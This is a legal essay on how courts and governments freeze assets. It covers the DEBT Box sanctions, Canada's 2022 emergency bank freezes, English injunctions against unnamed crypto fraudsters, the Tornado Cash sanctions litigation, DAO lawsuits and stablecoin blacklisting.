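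Shelby refused that request on 18 March 2024 and sanctioned the SEC, a step that Schwartz (2024) called unprecedented. In an 80-page order, he found that the SEC had acted in bad faith and made it pay the legal fees and costs caused by the restraining order, according to The Block's *Utah judge denies SEC's motion to dismiss DEBT Box case, imposes sanctions*.

Unlike private claimants, federal agencies don't have to post security for a temporary freeze. DEBT Box therefore had no bond to claim against, and an award of legal costs does not replace lost customers. The judge eventually caught the mistake, but only after the company had a chance to answer, because nobody was at the first hearing to tell him that the evidence of overseas transfers was a guess.

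### Canada's order to the banks in February 2022

Canada's government froze protesters' accounts in 2022 without going to a judge. From late January, opponents of COVID-19 rules blocked central Ottawa with hundreds of trucks, and other groups blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, a 1988 law that no government had used before.

The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) came into force the next day. It required financial firms to stop dealing with the property of any "designated person". Unlike with sanctions, the government did not publish a list of names. The term covered anyone who took part "directly or indirectly" in a banned protest, including by giving money to support it. Banks, credit unions, insurers, payment companies and crowdfunding sites had to identify which of their customers met this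 definition and report them to the police or the intelligence service. The order protected firms from lawsuits for complying. Only financial firms had to carry out the order, but they had to freeze the money of any customer who met the definition, whether or not that customer worked in finance.

In practice most of the names came from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Banks checked their records against details from the police, as a lawyer for the Canadian Bankers Association testified in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2022). They also froze some accounts on their own judgment. The government had briefed the banks on the order only verbally, and when they asked the police how to identify other protesters, they were told to "leverage the news". The RCMP also sent crypto platforms a list of wallet addresses they were barred from dealing with, according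 to The Logic's *Investment managers react to emergency orders to stop funding convoy protests*.

The police passed on information about some 57 people and organisations, and firms froze about 257 accounts. A finance department official, Isabelle Jacques, gave a slightly higher figure of about 280 financial products, including credit cards and lines of credit. She put the total at about C$8 million, of which C$3.8 million came from a single payment company. Firms began releasing the money on 21 February. The government revoked the order on 23 February, and by the next day firms had lifted every freeze made under it. Some accounts stayed frozen under separate court orders.

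The order made no exception for living costs, and banks froze entire joint accounts. A protester's spouse who had not been near Ottawa could lose access to money for rent or child support. Bankers asked for humanitarian exceptions, but the government ended the order before deciding on them. People also had no procedure for challenging their status as a designated person, whereas a target of US sanctions can at least petition OFAC.

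### The Canadian rulings, 2023 to 2026

Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry that the Emergencies Act requires, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold for declaring an emergency. But he found that the financial measures had affected too many people, although the government had meant to target only the protest's leaders and main supporters, according to rdnewsnow.

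The courts disagreed with him about whether the threshold had been met. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and that parts of the measures breached Canada's Charter of Rights. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed on 16 January 2026, in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). It held that the government had lacked reasonable grounds to believe that the protests threatened national security, as the act defines it, or that existing laws could not deal with them.

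The appeal judges were more favourable to the government on the freezes themselves. The Charter protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures, but the judges read this as a protection of privacy, not property. They reasoned that an account holder who can't withdraw money has lost no privacy, so the freeze was not a seizure. The American judge in the KindHearts case had reached the opposite conclusion under the Fourth Amendment, which also protects possession.

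The order's requirement that firms hand customers' financial information to the police did breach the Charter. Firms had to do this, even without a warrant, whenever they had "reason to believe" that a customer was a designated person. The judges called it "troubling in the extreme" that banks might have identified such customers from news reports and social media. They suggested that the government could have required a higher standard of suspicion, prior approval and a way to appeal.

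The judges did not decide whether Canada can freeze an account without due process. An older statute, the Canadian Bill of Rights, protects property with a right to due process, but the two litigants whose accounts had been frozen did not rely on it. The parties who did rely on it had no standing because the measures had not affected their accounts.

On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal. Its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists filing deadlines up to 10 May 2027 but no hearing date, so a ruling will probably come more than five years after the banks released the last account.

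## Court orders against people nobody can name, 2018 to 2026

The SEC could sue the unknown buyers of the Heinz options because American courts have long allowed lawsuits against unnamed defendants. English courts mostly refused such lawsuits until 2003. They now let fraud victims freeze the assets of "persons unknown", whom the claimant describes by what they did.

### Why a defendant needed a name

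English claimants could once sue a fictional "John Doe" when they didn't know the real defendant's name. Parliament ended the practice in 1852, though it survives in the United States and Canada (Sumption 2019, *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance Co Ltd*). The rule that replaced it could leave claimants unable to sue. In the 1920s, Friern Barnet council had a right to charge the owners of land beside Alexandra Road for work on the road, but could not find out who they were. The Court of Appeal would not let the council sue "the owners", because the official form required a defendant's name and address.

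The law changed in 2003, when a judge held that a claimant may describe a defendant instead of naming one, if the description makes clear who falls within it and who does not. Someone had stolen copies of an unpublished Harry Potter novel from the printers and offered them to newspapers. The judge granted the publisher an injunction against whoever had made the offers or had the books. The thieves might ignore the order, but a newspaper that knowingly dealt with them risked punishment for contempt. Under a freezing injunction, a bank that knowingly helps a defendant move frozen money runs the same risk.

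### CMOC's missing £7 million

In October 2017 CMOC Sales & Marketing, the London subsidiary of a Chinese mining group, discovered that hackers had stolen more than £7 million from its bank account. They had broken into a senior manager's email and sent payment instructions to the Bank of China in the manager's name. The hackers moved US$6,913,503.90 and €1,270,679.30 to banks in several countries, according to *How can victims of cyber fraud fight back?* (2018), a briefing by the law firm HFW. CMOC knew only the receiving banks and the payees' names shown on its bank statement, and those names could be false.

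CMOC described the defendants as the owners of the accounts that had received money directly from it, and listed the amounts and the time of the fraud. Later in 2017, the Commercial Court accepted this description and granted the first worldwide freezing injunction against persons unknown.

The order had two purposes, as CMOC's lawyers explain in Arbitration.ru's *New Tools for Fighting Fraud*. It let CMOC notify the banks, which could then stop the money leaving, and it gave the court a basis for ordering the banks to reveal who held the accounts. CMOC obtained disclosure orders against about 40 banks. It added account holders to the injunction by name if they appeared to be part of the fraud, and left out those who seemed to have received the money innocently.

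By the trial in 2018, CMOC had traced money to more than 25 jurisdictions. Some defendants had left the addresses they gave their banks, so the court let CMOC send them documents through WhatsApp and Facebook. The court gave judgment against 28 identified people and the persons unknown. The lawyers report that CMOC recovered a "significant portion" of the money but give no figure.

### Squatters and hit-and-run drivers

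The Supreme Court set limits on these lawsuits in February 2019, in a case about a car accident. In May 2013 a Nissan Micra had collided with Bianca Cameron's car, and its driver did not stop. Cameron wanted to sue "the person unknown driving" the Micra, because the car's insurer would have to pay any judgment she won.

Sumption, giving the unanimous judgment, contrasted the driver with a squatter. A court can find an unnamed squatter at the property and leave the legal papers on the door. Sumption wrote that "it cannot be enough that the wrongdoer himself knows who he is." Cameron's description referred only to something the driver had done in the past, and it gave no way to contact the driver or to tell whether any particular person was the one she meant.

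A claimant who sues an unnamed person must describe them in a way that makes it possible to locate or communicate with them. The claimant must also serve (deliver) the papers by a method that can reasonably be expected to bring the case to the defendant's attention. Sumption based this on the principle that nobody should be subject to a court without a chance to be heard.

He still left room for freezing injunctions. A court can act in an emergency before the claimant has served the papers, as long as the order is provisional. Enforcing an injunction may also alert the defendant, since someone whose bank refuses a payment will want to know why. That reasoning works for an account at a bank or exchange. But if the owner of a private wallet keeps the key, the wallet works as before and the owner may not notice the injunction.

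English judges have disagreed about whether they can give final judgment against people who remain unidentified. In *Boonyaem v Persons Unknown* (2023), the High Court refused. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another judge granted judgment against unidentified crypto fraudsters in *Mooij v Persons Unknown* (2024) because the claimant had served them by methods the court had approved.

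### How English law came to treat bitcoin as property

A claimant who can show that stolen tokens still belong to them can ask for a proprietary injunction. This order protects particular assets the claimant says they own, while an ordinary freezing injunction covers the defendant's assets up to a set value. Before granting a proprietary injunction over bitcoin, a judge had to decide whether bitcoin was property.

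English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: "things in possession", which a person can physically hold, such as a gold bar, and "things in action", which are rights that someone can enforce by suing, such as a bank balance. Bitcoin is neither, because nobody can physically hold it and it isn't a right that its owner can enforce against anyone by suing.

On 13 December 2019, Mr Justice Bryan considered whether bitcoin counts as property, in a case about a ransom. Hackers had encrypted a company's computers, and its insurer, known in the case as AA, paid them $950,000 in the form of 109.25 bitcoins. AA traced 96 of these to an address linked to the exchange Bitfinex. The High Court's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), an official summary, explains why Bryan treated bitcoin as property. It was definable, other people could identify and acquire it, and it had some permanence.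 English courts had also treated milk quotas and carbon emissions allowances as property, although, like bitcoin, these didn't fit neatly into the two traditional categories, things in possession and things in action.

Bryan granted a proprietary injunction over the 96 bitcoins but postponed AA's application for a freezing injunction. He heard the case in private, partly because publicity might have prompted the hackers to move the money.

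Courts in other countries have also made orders against unnamed crypto thieves, including one in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 after the Binance theft. In *CLM v CLN* (2022), Singapore's High Court granted a worldwide freezing injunction against the unknown people who stole an American businessman's bitcoin and ether. The order covered anyone who took part in the theft but excluded companies that only provided hosting or trading facilities.

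These rulings were made before any trial. After a trial in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, Farnhill (2024) reached the same conclusion about USDT, a dollar stablecoin issued by Tether. He held that USDT was a distinct form of property, neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action, though neither side had disputed that it was property. Parliament then passed the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, under which a digital thing can be property even if it belongs to neither traditional category. The Act doesn't list which digital things qualify, so judges still decide case by case.

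### A court order sent as a token

Fabrizio D'Aloia had lost about 2.1 million USDT and 230,000 USDC, another dollar stablecoin, through a fake trading website. He didn't know who ran it, but he knew which wallets had first received his tokens. In 2022 the High Court let him serve the fraudsters by sending a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique digital token, to those wallets. Blake Morgan's *High Court permits service by Non-Fungible Token (NFT)* notes that a New York court had allowed the same method on 2 June that year. The English judge thought an NFT would make the fraudsters more likely to learn of the case, according to the National Law Review.

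The NFT contains the court papers or a link to them. A Bitcoin address can receive a link in an OP_RETURN message, a short text attached to a transaction. Either method reaches an address the key holder controls, much like leaving papers at a squatter's door. But the key holder may never look, and people who own crypto have good reason not to open links from strangers.

### Making an exchange name its customer

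An exchange can often identify a thief when nobody else can. English judges can order it to do so under two similar powers, named after the cases *Norwich Pharmacal* and *Bankers Trust*. A *Bankers Trust* order covers information about a claimant's missing property. A judge will grant one only if there are good grounds to think the property belonged to the claimant and a real prospect that the information will help to find or preserve it. The order should go no further than necessary, and the judge weighs the claimant's need against the customer's privacy and the burden on the exchange. The claimant must promise to pay the exchange's expenses, compensate it for losses and use the information only to trace the assets.

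For years it was unclear whether English courts could serve these orders on companies abroad. In 2016 a judge held that no rule allowed service of a *Norwich Pharmacal* order overseas, so CMOC's lawyers had to seek a *Bankers Trust* order instead. A new rule has allowed service abroad since 1 October 2022, but it cannot force an exchange based abroad to comply.

### Stephen Wilden's 32 bitcoins

Stephen Wilden, the managing director of a German engineering company, bought bitcoin in about 2019 through EuropeFX, an online platform that later closed. On 1 December 2025 a man calling himself Brian Smith phoned and offered to recover it. Smith knew the dates and balances of Wilden's old account, so Wilden believed him. Over the next eight weeks Smith persuaded him to buy more bitcoin and send it to wallets that Wilden thought were his own, supposedly to meet technical and regulatory requirements.

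Wilden sent 32.4572826 bitcoins, worth €2,586,845, in 49 transactions. On 26 January 2026 Smith said the last step was complete. No bitcoin came back, Wilden's password stopped working, and Smith stopped replying. *Stephen Wilden v Person Unknown* (Vassall-Adams, 2026) gives the dates of what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 26 January |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Investigators finish their tracing report | 48 |
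| 17 March | Mrs Justice Obi freezes Smith's assets and orders disclosure, without notice | 50 |
| 14 May | Return hearing, which neither defendant attends | 108 |
| 5 June | Vassall-Adams continues the freeze until trial | 130 |

Obi made the order two days after the report's date, so the court caused little of the delay. Smith had seven weeks to move the bitcoin while Wilden found lawyers and investigators.

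The investigators traced all the bitcoin through several wallets to HTX, an exchange formerly called Huobi. The thieves had mixed it with other people's funds on the way, and HTX received 33.03826 bitcoins in total. To work out Wilden's share, the investigators used the "last in, first out" convention. Suppose ten coins from one victim enter a wallet, followed by ten from another, and then ten coins leave. Under this convention the second victim's coins have left, but under "first in, first out" they are still there.

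Vassall-Adams accepted the report and found that Wilden had a good arguable case that Smith had deceived him. He thought the risk that Smith would move the money was very high, because Smith had already tried to hide it. He let Wilden send Smith the claim form by email, the only way Wilden had to contact him. Wilden had lost his life savings and couldn't afford a strong undertaking in damages, but the judge accepted what he could offer.

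HTX did not comply with the disclosure order. Wilden's lawyers had asked it to freeze bitcoin worth as much as he had lost, identify the accounts that received his coins and keep its records. It sent formulaic replies that recommended contacting the local police and promised to escalate the request. Vassall-Adams wrote that HTX was "providing a safe haven for the proceeds of crime". He ordered Smith and Huobi Global, the Panamanian company believed to own HTX, to pay Wilden's legal costs of £60,993.91.

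That threat may not worry the company much. The FCA has put HTX on its warning list for operating in Britain without authorisation, is suing it over its marketing, and alleges that the company hides who owns it. Vassall-Adams called Huobi's location "opaque" and let Wilden serve it by email as well. So although the injunction can forbid Smith to spend the bitcoin, HTX could still let him withdraw it. Wilden did not know whether it was still on the exchange.

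Freshfields' *Tracing cryptoassets in the English High Court* (2026) treats the ruling as confirmation that deliberate mixing doesn't prevent a freeze, but nobody appeared in court to challenge the tracing. D'Aloia's tracing evidence failed when it was challenged.

### Defining the defendants in *Smithers*

Claimants can avoid some of these tracing problems by suing everyone who took part in a fraud, whether or not they hold the claimant's coins. The claimants in *Smithers v Persons Unknown* (2026) sued users of Inferno Drainer, a program that criminals bought and put on fake crypto websites. Visitors who connected their wallets approved what they thought were ordinary transactions and lost their tokens. In mid-February the claimants got a without-notice order freezing accounts linked to the fraud, according to Enyo Law's *Recent guidance from the High Court on establishing jurisdiction in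 crypto-fraud claims* (2026).

Stephen Midwinter, sitting as a High Court judge, continued the freeze in March. The claimants had defined the defendants by particular accounts that their experts connected to Inferno Drainer. They did not say that those accounts held their tokens. They argued that the account holders, whoever they were, had joined an unlawful conspiracy and owed damages for it (Bushell, 2026, *Commercial Court Finds Good Arguable Case That, Where Cryptoassets Were Taken From*). Such a claim lets the court freeze all the alleged conspirators' assets, not just the stolen ones (Tonnard, 2026, *Jurisdictional Gateways and Freezing Orders*).

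This definition fits the rule in *Cameron* fairly well, because an exchange can match an account to a customer. But it depends heavily on the expert's judgment about who belongs to the conspiracy. By the time the judge continued the order, it no longer covered one account, because that account was operated for several users and freezing it could have exposed the claimants to large claims for damages. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *High Court crypto fraud decision reflects victim focused approach* advises claimants to define the group tightly, and the undertaking in damages gives them a financial reason to do so.

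Midwinter also had to decide whether an English court could hear the claim. He found a good arguable case that someone who loses crypto while living in England suffers the damage in England. He saw little use in debating where the tokens were technically "located". But he questioned how much a freezing order could achieve against unidentified people whose exchanges were overseas. The claimants answered that they would seek judgment and then enforce it where the exchanges were based. Their solicitors were also considering asking foreign courts to enforce the freeze if the exchanges did not comply voluntarily.

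### What claimants have recovered

There seem to be no published figures on how often these orders lead to repayment. CMOC did well partly because the money stolen from it had gone into accounts at banks, many of which could identify their customers. The crypto cases have gone less well. After winning its injunction, AA abandoned its claims and had to pay Bitfinex's legal costs, according to CYK (2021), the law firm that represented the exchange.

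D'Aloia settled with Binance but lost at trial against Bitkub, a Thai exchange. His expert produced two reports with very different results and did not strictly follow the tracing method he claimed to use (Wyatt and Whitehouse, *D'Aloia*, 2024), so D'Aloia couldn't prove that any of his USDT had reached Bitkub. The tokens he was pursuing had left the exchange anyway. Farnhill found that Bitkub had let the customer repeatedly exceed its withdrawal limits, despite signs of money laundering.

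Exchanges can also raise a defence based on how they store tokens. Binance moves customers' deposits into shared wallets and credits each customer with a balance, much as a bank does. In *Piroozzadeh v Persons Unknown* (2023), it argued that it had bought the deposited tokens in exchange for the credit, so the victim no longer owned them. The court cancelled the victim's injunction because he had not told the judge about this possible defence at the first hearing. An order that freezes the customer's balance avoids the question of who owns the tokens, but it helps only if the customer hasn't withdrawn the money.

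Some claimants have won final orders. In *Gary Jones v Persons Unknown* (2022), the claimant asked the court to order the company that controlled a wallet to hand over 89.6 bitcoins. A company called Kyrrex later tried to overturn the resulting judgment, but the court refused, according to Reed Smith's *More lessons for crypto exchanges*.

Two women lost about £10.5 million to a fake trading business, the last of it on 10 October 2025. Their case, *Smithers and Usanova v Persons Unknown*, seems to be unrelated to the Inferno Drainer lawsuit. In March 2026 they served the holders of the receiving addresses by NFT or OP_RETURN message. Mr Justice Bright later ordered most of those defendants to return the bitcoin and pay compensation for the other tokens. The women did not seek judgment over three of the addresses because they could not serve anyone there.

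The women had won a judgment, although the title of the law firm's account, Cadbury's *Served on the blockchain*, calls this a "£10.5m cryptoasset recovery". They had traced some of the tokens to private addresses, where only a key holder can return them. The judgment is still useful because they can try to enforce it if the tokens later reach an exchange that obeys court orders.

Few victims can afford to take such a case this far. Wilden's legal costs of about £61,000 were small compared with his loss, but someone who had sent Smith £20,000 would have spent more on the case than they had lost.

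All of these cases rest on the assumption that a human or a company controls the wallet. Jones described his unknown defendants as "individuals or companies", and AA sued the "persons unknown" who owned or controlled the 96 bitcoins. Service by NFT depends on someone reading the message, and the threat of prison for contempt works only on a human. None of these judges had to decide what to do if software held the only key.

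## Sanctions and lawsuits aimed at software and leaderless organisations, 2022 to 2025

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash, a program for hiding crypto payments, on its sanctions list. Nobody, not even its developers, could change the main part of the program or switch it off. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to freeze that code, because nobody could own it. Meanwhile, judges in California let a regulator and a private investor sue two crypto organisations that had never registered as companies. The judges allowed the lawsuits because people ran the organisations by voting.

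### How Tornado Cash hid payments

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain whose own currency is ether. Some Ethereum addresses belong to people with private keys. Others hold a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that runs when a user sends it the right input. A smart contract can receive tokens and pay them out under fixed rules, without a person approving each payment.

The main Tornado Cash contracts were pools. Someone who wanted to hide the source of 100 ether sent it to the 100-ether pool and received a secret code, which they could later use to withdraw 100 ether to a different address. Because thousands of people deposited the same amount, it was very hard for anyone reading the blockchain to match a deposit to its withdrawal.

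The network charges a fee for each withdrawal, and a new address has no ether to pay it. Users who sent it ether from an old address would reveal that the two were linked. Most users therefore used a relayer, a third party who paid the fee, then deducted the fee and their own charge from the withdrawal.

Lawyers call a smart contract mutable if its developer keeps the power to alter or disable it. If the developer gives up that power, the contract becomes immutable and nobody can regain control of it. The Tornado Cash developers released their first contracts in 2019 and could at first update the pools. They gave up that control in 2020, in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

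They then set up a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote on changes to software, and created a token, TORN, that gave its holders votes. TORN holders could add features, but no vote could alter the pools. Holders who locked up their tokens to vote also received a share of the fees charged by most relayers. These payments went through a separate contract that could still be changed.

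### The "entity" behind the code

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, designated Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. Criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022). The announcement attributed $455 million of this to a theft by the Lazarus Group, North Korean state hackers already under sanctions, and about $104 million to two other thefts. When OFAC issued a new designation three months later, its press release cited the same three thefts but omitted the $7 billion figure.

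The August listing of Tornado Cash covered a website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, at least twenty of which were immutable. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022) called it the first designation of a "non-entity software protocol". But OFAC's notice (2022) listed Tornado Cash as an "Entity", a classification OFAC needed because it can designate only people and organisations.

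WorldECR's *OFAC clarifies definition of designated 'Tornado Cash person'* quotes the explanation OFAC gave when it replaced the designation in November. OFAC said the entity had two parts: the founders and developers who launched and promoted the service, and the DAO that voted on new features. It described the smart contracts as tools that this organisation used. OFAC did not designate any founder, developer or DAO member individually at that stage.

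From the day of the designation, Americans could not lawfully use the pools, and anyone with ether inside needed a licence from OFAC to withdraw it. The pools kept running. Roman Semenov, one of the founders, had said in January 2022 that the program was designed to be "unstoppable", according to the law firm Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022).

### The users lose in Texas

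Six users sued the Treasury. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a person or entity, that the immutable contracts were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them, and the Treasury had to win on all three points.

In August 2023, in *Joseph Van Loon, et al. v. Department of Treasury, et al*, Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found that Tornado Cash's founders, developers and DAO were an "association" in the ordinary sense, a body of people who combine for a common purpose. He based this on the fact that together they had advertised jobs, set the relayers' terms and kept a fund to pay contributors. The users who sued objected that many TORN holders never voted. Pitman answered that a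 company still exists even though many of its shareholders never vote.

He then classed the smart contracts as property because OFAC's regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature whatsoever". The users had compared a smart contract to a vending machine. He replied that a vending machine makes a standing offer, which a customer accepts by inserting a coin, and that this forms a contract even though no shopkeeper is present.

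On the third point, Pitman relied on the relayers. They handled about 84% of transactions, and their fees gave the DAO a regular income. The users replied that a power company profits from hot weather without owning the weather. Pitman pointed out that the company does own its lines, and he thought the smart contracts were more like the power lines.

### The appeals court asks who can own the code

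The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed the decision on 26 November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) wrote for a unanimous three-judge panel and decided the case only on the second point, whether the immutable contracts were property.

Pitman had been prepared to accept OFAC's reading of its own rules unless it was plainly wrong. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended a similar practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes, so the appeal judges decided for themselves how best to read IEEPA, the 1977 sanctions law. The law doesn't define property, so Willett consulted dictionaries from the period and older legal writers. He concluded that property means something a person can own. An owner must have at least some control over the thing and, typically, the right to keep others from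 using it.

No one, including the developers, can alter or remove the pools or stop anyone else from using them. Willett noted that even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

The Treasury then relied on its regulations, which list contracts, services and "any other property". The court held that these broad terms cover only things a person can own, because everything else on the list, from bank deposits to patents, can be owned. It also held that the pools are neither contracts nor services. A contract needs two parties, and a user who deposits ether in a pool has no counterparty. The court distinguished the pools from a vending machine, whose owner can change the prices or unplug it, because Tornado Cash could not shut the pools down. It reasoned that a service requires human effort, and that the code is a tool people may use to provide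 one.

The relayers' fees did not support the Treasury's case either. They came through the mutable contract, not the pools, and went to individual TORN holders. The Treasury had not shown that any of those holders were foreign, or that the organisation it had designated received any of the money.

The step from lacking control to lacking ownership is open to question, because someone who drops a ring down a mineshaft can no longer use it or keep others away from it but still owns it. The developers gave up control deliberately and permanently, which looks more like throwing the ring away. Even then, a stranger could find the ring and become its owner, while nobody could ever take charge of the pools. The court's conclusion therefore seems sound for this code, but applying the same reasoning to every asset that is out of reach would be risky.

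### What *Van Loon* left undecided

The appeals court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity or had an interest in the contracts, so it neither approved nor rejected Pitman's finding that founders, developers and token holders can form an association.

The ruling also does not protect mutable contracts. Willett acknowledged that people can own some smart contracts, and noted that developers could disconnect a mutable one to comply with sanctions. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to give up control, which may conflict with other laws. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* cites legislation requiring a DAO's smart contracts to "be capable of upgrade or amendment". A DAO that complies may bring its contracts within OFAC's reach.

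### Delisting and the final judgment

OFAC removed Tornado Cash, including its website and mutable contracts, from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The Treasury did not concede that it had broken the law. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision* quotes the Treasury's explanation for the removal, which cited a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" raised by sanctions on new technology.

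The Treasury then argued that the lawsuit was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide. In its filing, it stressed that the appeal judges had distinguished mutable contracts from immutable ones and had not ruled on the entity question, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. The users wanted a judgment that would stop OFAC from relisting the program. They got one on 28 April, when Pitman ruled that the designation was unlawful. Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al* (2025) reports that he permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

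Coin Center, a group that lobbies for crypto users, had brought a similar case in Florida and lost in 2023. In July 2025 the appeals court there vacated that decision and dismissed the case as moot, so no second appeals court ruled on whether OFAC can freeze immutable code.

The sanctions had lasted more than 31 months. They applied to American users immediately but never stopped the pools from operating, so they restrained people who obeyed the law far more than the hackers.

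The program's developers were easier to sanction and prosecute than the program itself. OFAC added Semenov to its sanctions list in August 2023, and the delisting notice from OFAC (2025) kept him there, along with eight of his wallet addresses. A Dutch court convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted a third, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaching sanctions.

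### Suing the Ooki DAO through a help chat

Six weeks after the Tornado Cash designation, the CFTC, the American futures regulator, sued the Ooki DAO, which ran a program for making leveraged bets on crypto prices. These bets use borrowed money, so a $100 stake might gain or lose as much as a $500 stake normally would. The case tested the idea that token holders form an organisation.

The company bZeroX ran the program until August 2021, when its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, passed control to a DAO. In its complaint, the CFTC quoted one of them telling members that the change would leave the project unable to comply if regulators asked it to. On 22 September 2022 the company and both founders settled with the CFTC for $250,000. The same day, the CFTC sued the DAO in San Francisco for offering illegal trades and failing to register or check customers' identities.

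An unincorporated association is a group of people acting together for a common purpose without forming a company, such as a village cricket club. American federal courts let a claimant sue such a group in the group's own name to enforce federal law. The CFTC said that the Ooki association consisted of every token holder who had voted on how to run the business. Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, the Ooki program could be changed by these voters.

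Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented from the decision to sue. She objected that someone who voted on a minor matter could become liable for the whole business, while a richer holder who never voted would not. The rule could also discourage people from voting, even for proposals that would make the organisation obey the law.

The DAO had no office or registered agent to receive legal papers, so the CFTC sent the summons and complaint through the help chat on the Ooki website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. The judge approved this method in October 2022.

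Several crypto groups asked him to reconsider, although none of them represented the DAO. They argued that the DAO was a technology, and that the CFTC was suing a crowd of individuals and should find and serve each one. In December the judge rejected both arguments. He reasoned that the CFTC was suing the organisation, not its members, so whether any member would have to pay was a separate question. The DAO clearly knew about the case because people had discussed it in the forum. A busy forum is probably a more reliable way to notify a defendant than the tokens that English claimants have sent to thieves' wallets. As a precaution, the CFTC also served Bean and Kistner, whom it could identify as token holders.

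Nobody appeared for the DAO, and on 8 June 2023 the judge gave a default judgment. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered it to shut down its website. As a default judgment, the ruling carries less weight than one that followed a contested trial. The order also depended on people to carry it out. A web host can take down a site, but the smart contracts remain on the blockchain unless someone with control over them disables them.

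### When members have to pay

Members face a greater risk if a court treats their DAO as a general partnership. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to form a partnership. Each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts.

Judges have applied this rule to DAOs early in lawsuits, when they assume the claimant's allegations are true. In March 2023 a judge in San Diego let victims of a $55 million hack sue the founders and some investors of the Ooki DAO's predecessor as partners.

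*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) extended the idea to large investment firms. Lido pools people's ether and locks it up to help run the Ethereum network, which pays rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's token on an exchange, lost money and sued, alleging that the token was an unregistered security. On 18 November 2024, eight days before the *Van Loon* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria held that Samuels had plausibly described Lido as a general partnership. He rejected the argument that Lido was merely software, because people made its decisions.

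Chhabria let the claims proceed against three investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because Samuels alleged that they had taken part in running Lido. He dismissed the claims against a fourth, Robot Ventures, for lack of such allegations. The decision gives a claimant named defendants with offices and bank accounts, and those accounts are much easier to freeze than a smart contract. It doesn't make every token holder a partner, and Samuels would still have to prove his case.

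### Whether the law should reach ownerless code

Opponents of the Tornado Cash listing argue that sanctions are supposed to cut someone off from their property. If code has no owner, a listing deprives no one of it and mostly burdens lawful users such as Almeida. Ether can also arrive from a pool without the recipient's consent, so a stranger could put someone in breach of sanctions by sending them a few dollars' worth. The Treasury's announcement described the goal of sanctions as "a positive change in behavior", but immutable code cannot change its conduct or ask OFAC to remove it from the list, as an organisation can.

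The Treasury's supporters can reply that this rewards developers for making a dangerous program impossible to stop. The founders of Tornado Cash chose to give up control of the pools and kept promoting the service, while TORN holders collected fees from its use. A listing can't stop the code, but it can lead exchanges, websites and relayers to refuse to deal with it. Pools hide money well only if many people use them, so driving away lawful users would also make the hackers easier to trace. Willett accepted that leaving some uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions law had "real-world downsides", and suggested that Congress might update it.

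The opponents have the better reading of the law, which covers only property. This leaves a smaller gap than the Treasury suggested, because OFAC can still designate developers and may be able to freeze mutable contracts and the fees those contracts collect. The hardest case is a program whose developers have given up control, take no income from it and cannot be found.

### Targets without an owner

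After *Van Loon*, OFAC cannot use IEEPA to freeze a smart contract that nobody controls, at least in the three states where the ruling binds federal courts. If people still vote on how to run the software, the Ooki judgment shows that a court can treat the voters as an association, serve them through a website and rule in their absence. Neither outcome depended on who owned the money that the software handled.

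The ether in the Tornado Cash pools had owners, since each depositor could withdraw a fixed amount with a secret code. The Lazarus Group's share was legally frozen because the group itself was on the sanctions list, but the pool would still pay it out to anyone with the right code.

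## Freezes by companies that issue digital dollars

The Tornado Cash pools kept paying out ether because no company issues ether or can disable it. Stablecoins usually have an issuer that can freeze them in any wallet. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Tether often freezes tokens when police ask, while Circle usually waits for a court order. People who lost money have sued both companies.

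### How an issuer disables a wallet

A stablecoin runs on a smart contract that records how many tokens each wallet address holds. When someone pays a supplier 100 USDT, the contract lowers the payer's balance by 100 and raises the supplier's by the same amount. The contract also contains a blacklist, and it rejects any transfer of USDT from an address that Tether has added to that list.

Only people with the issuer's authorised keys can change the blacklist. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), a paper on emergency powers over crypto systems, classes this as control by a "signer set". A judge or official may have asked for the change but doesn't have to approve it on the blockchain. The issuer can blacklist an address without knowing whose it is.

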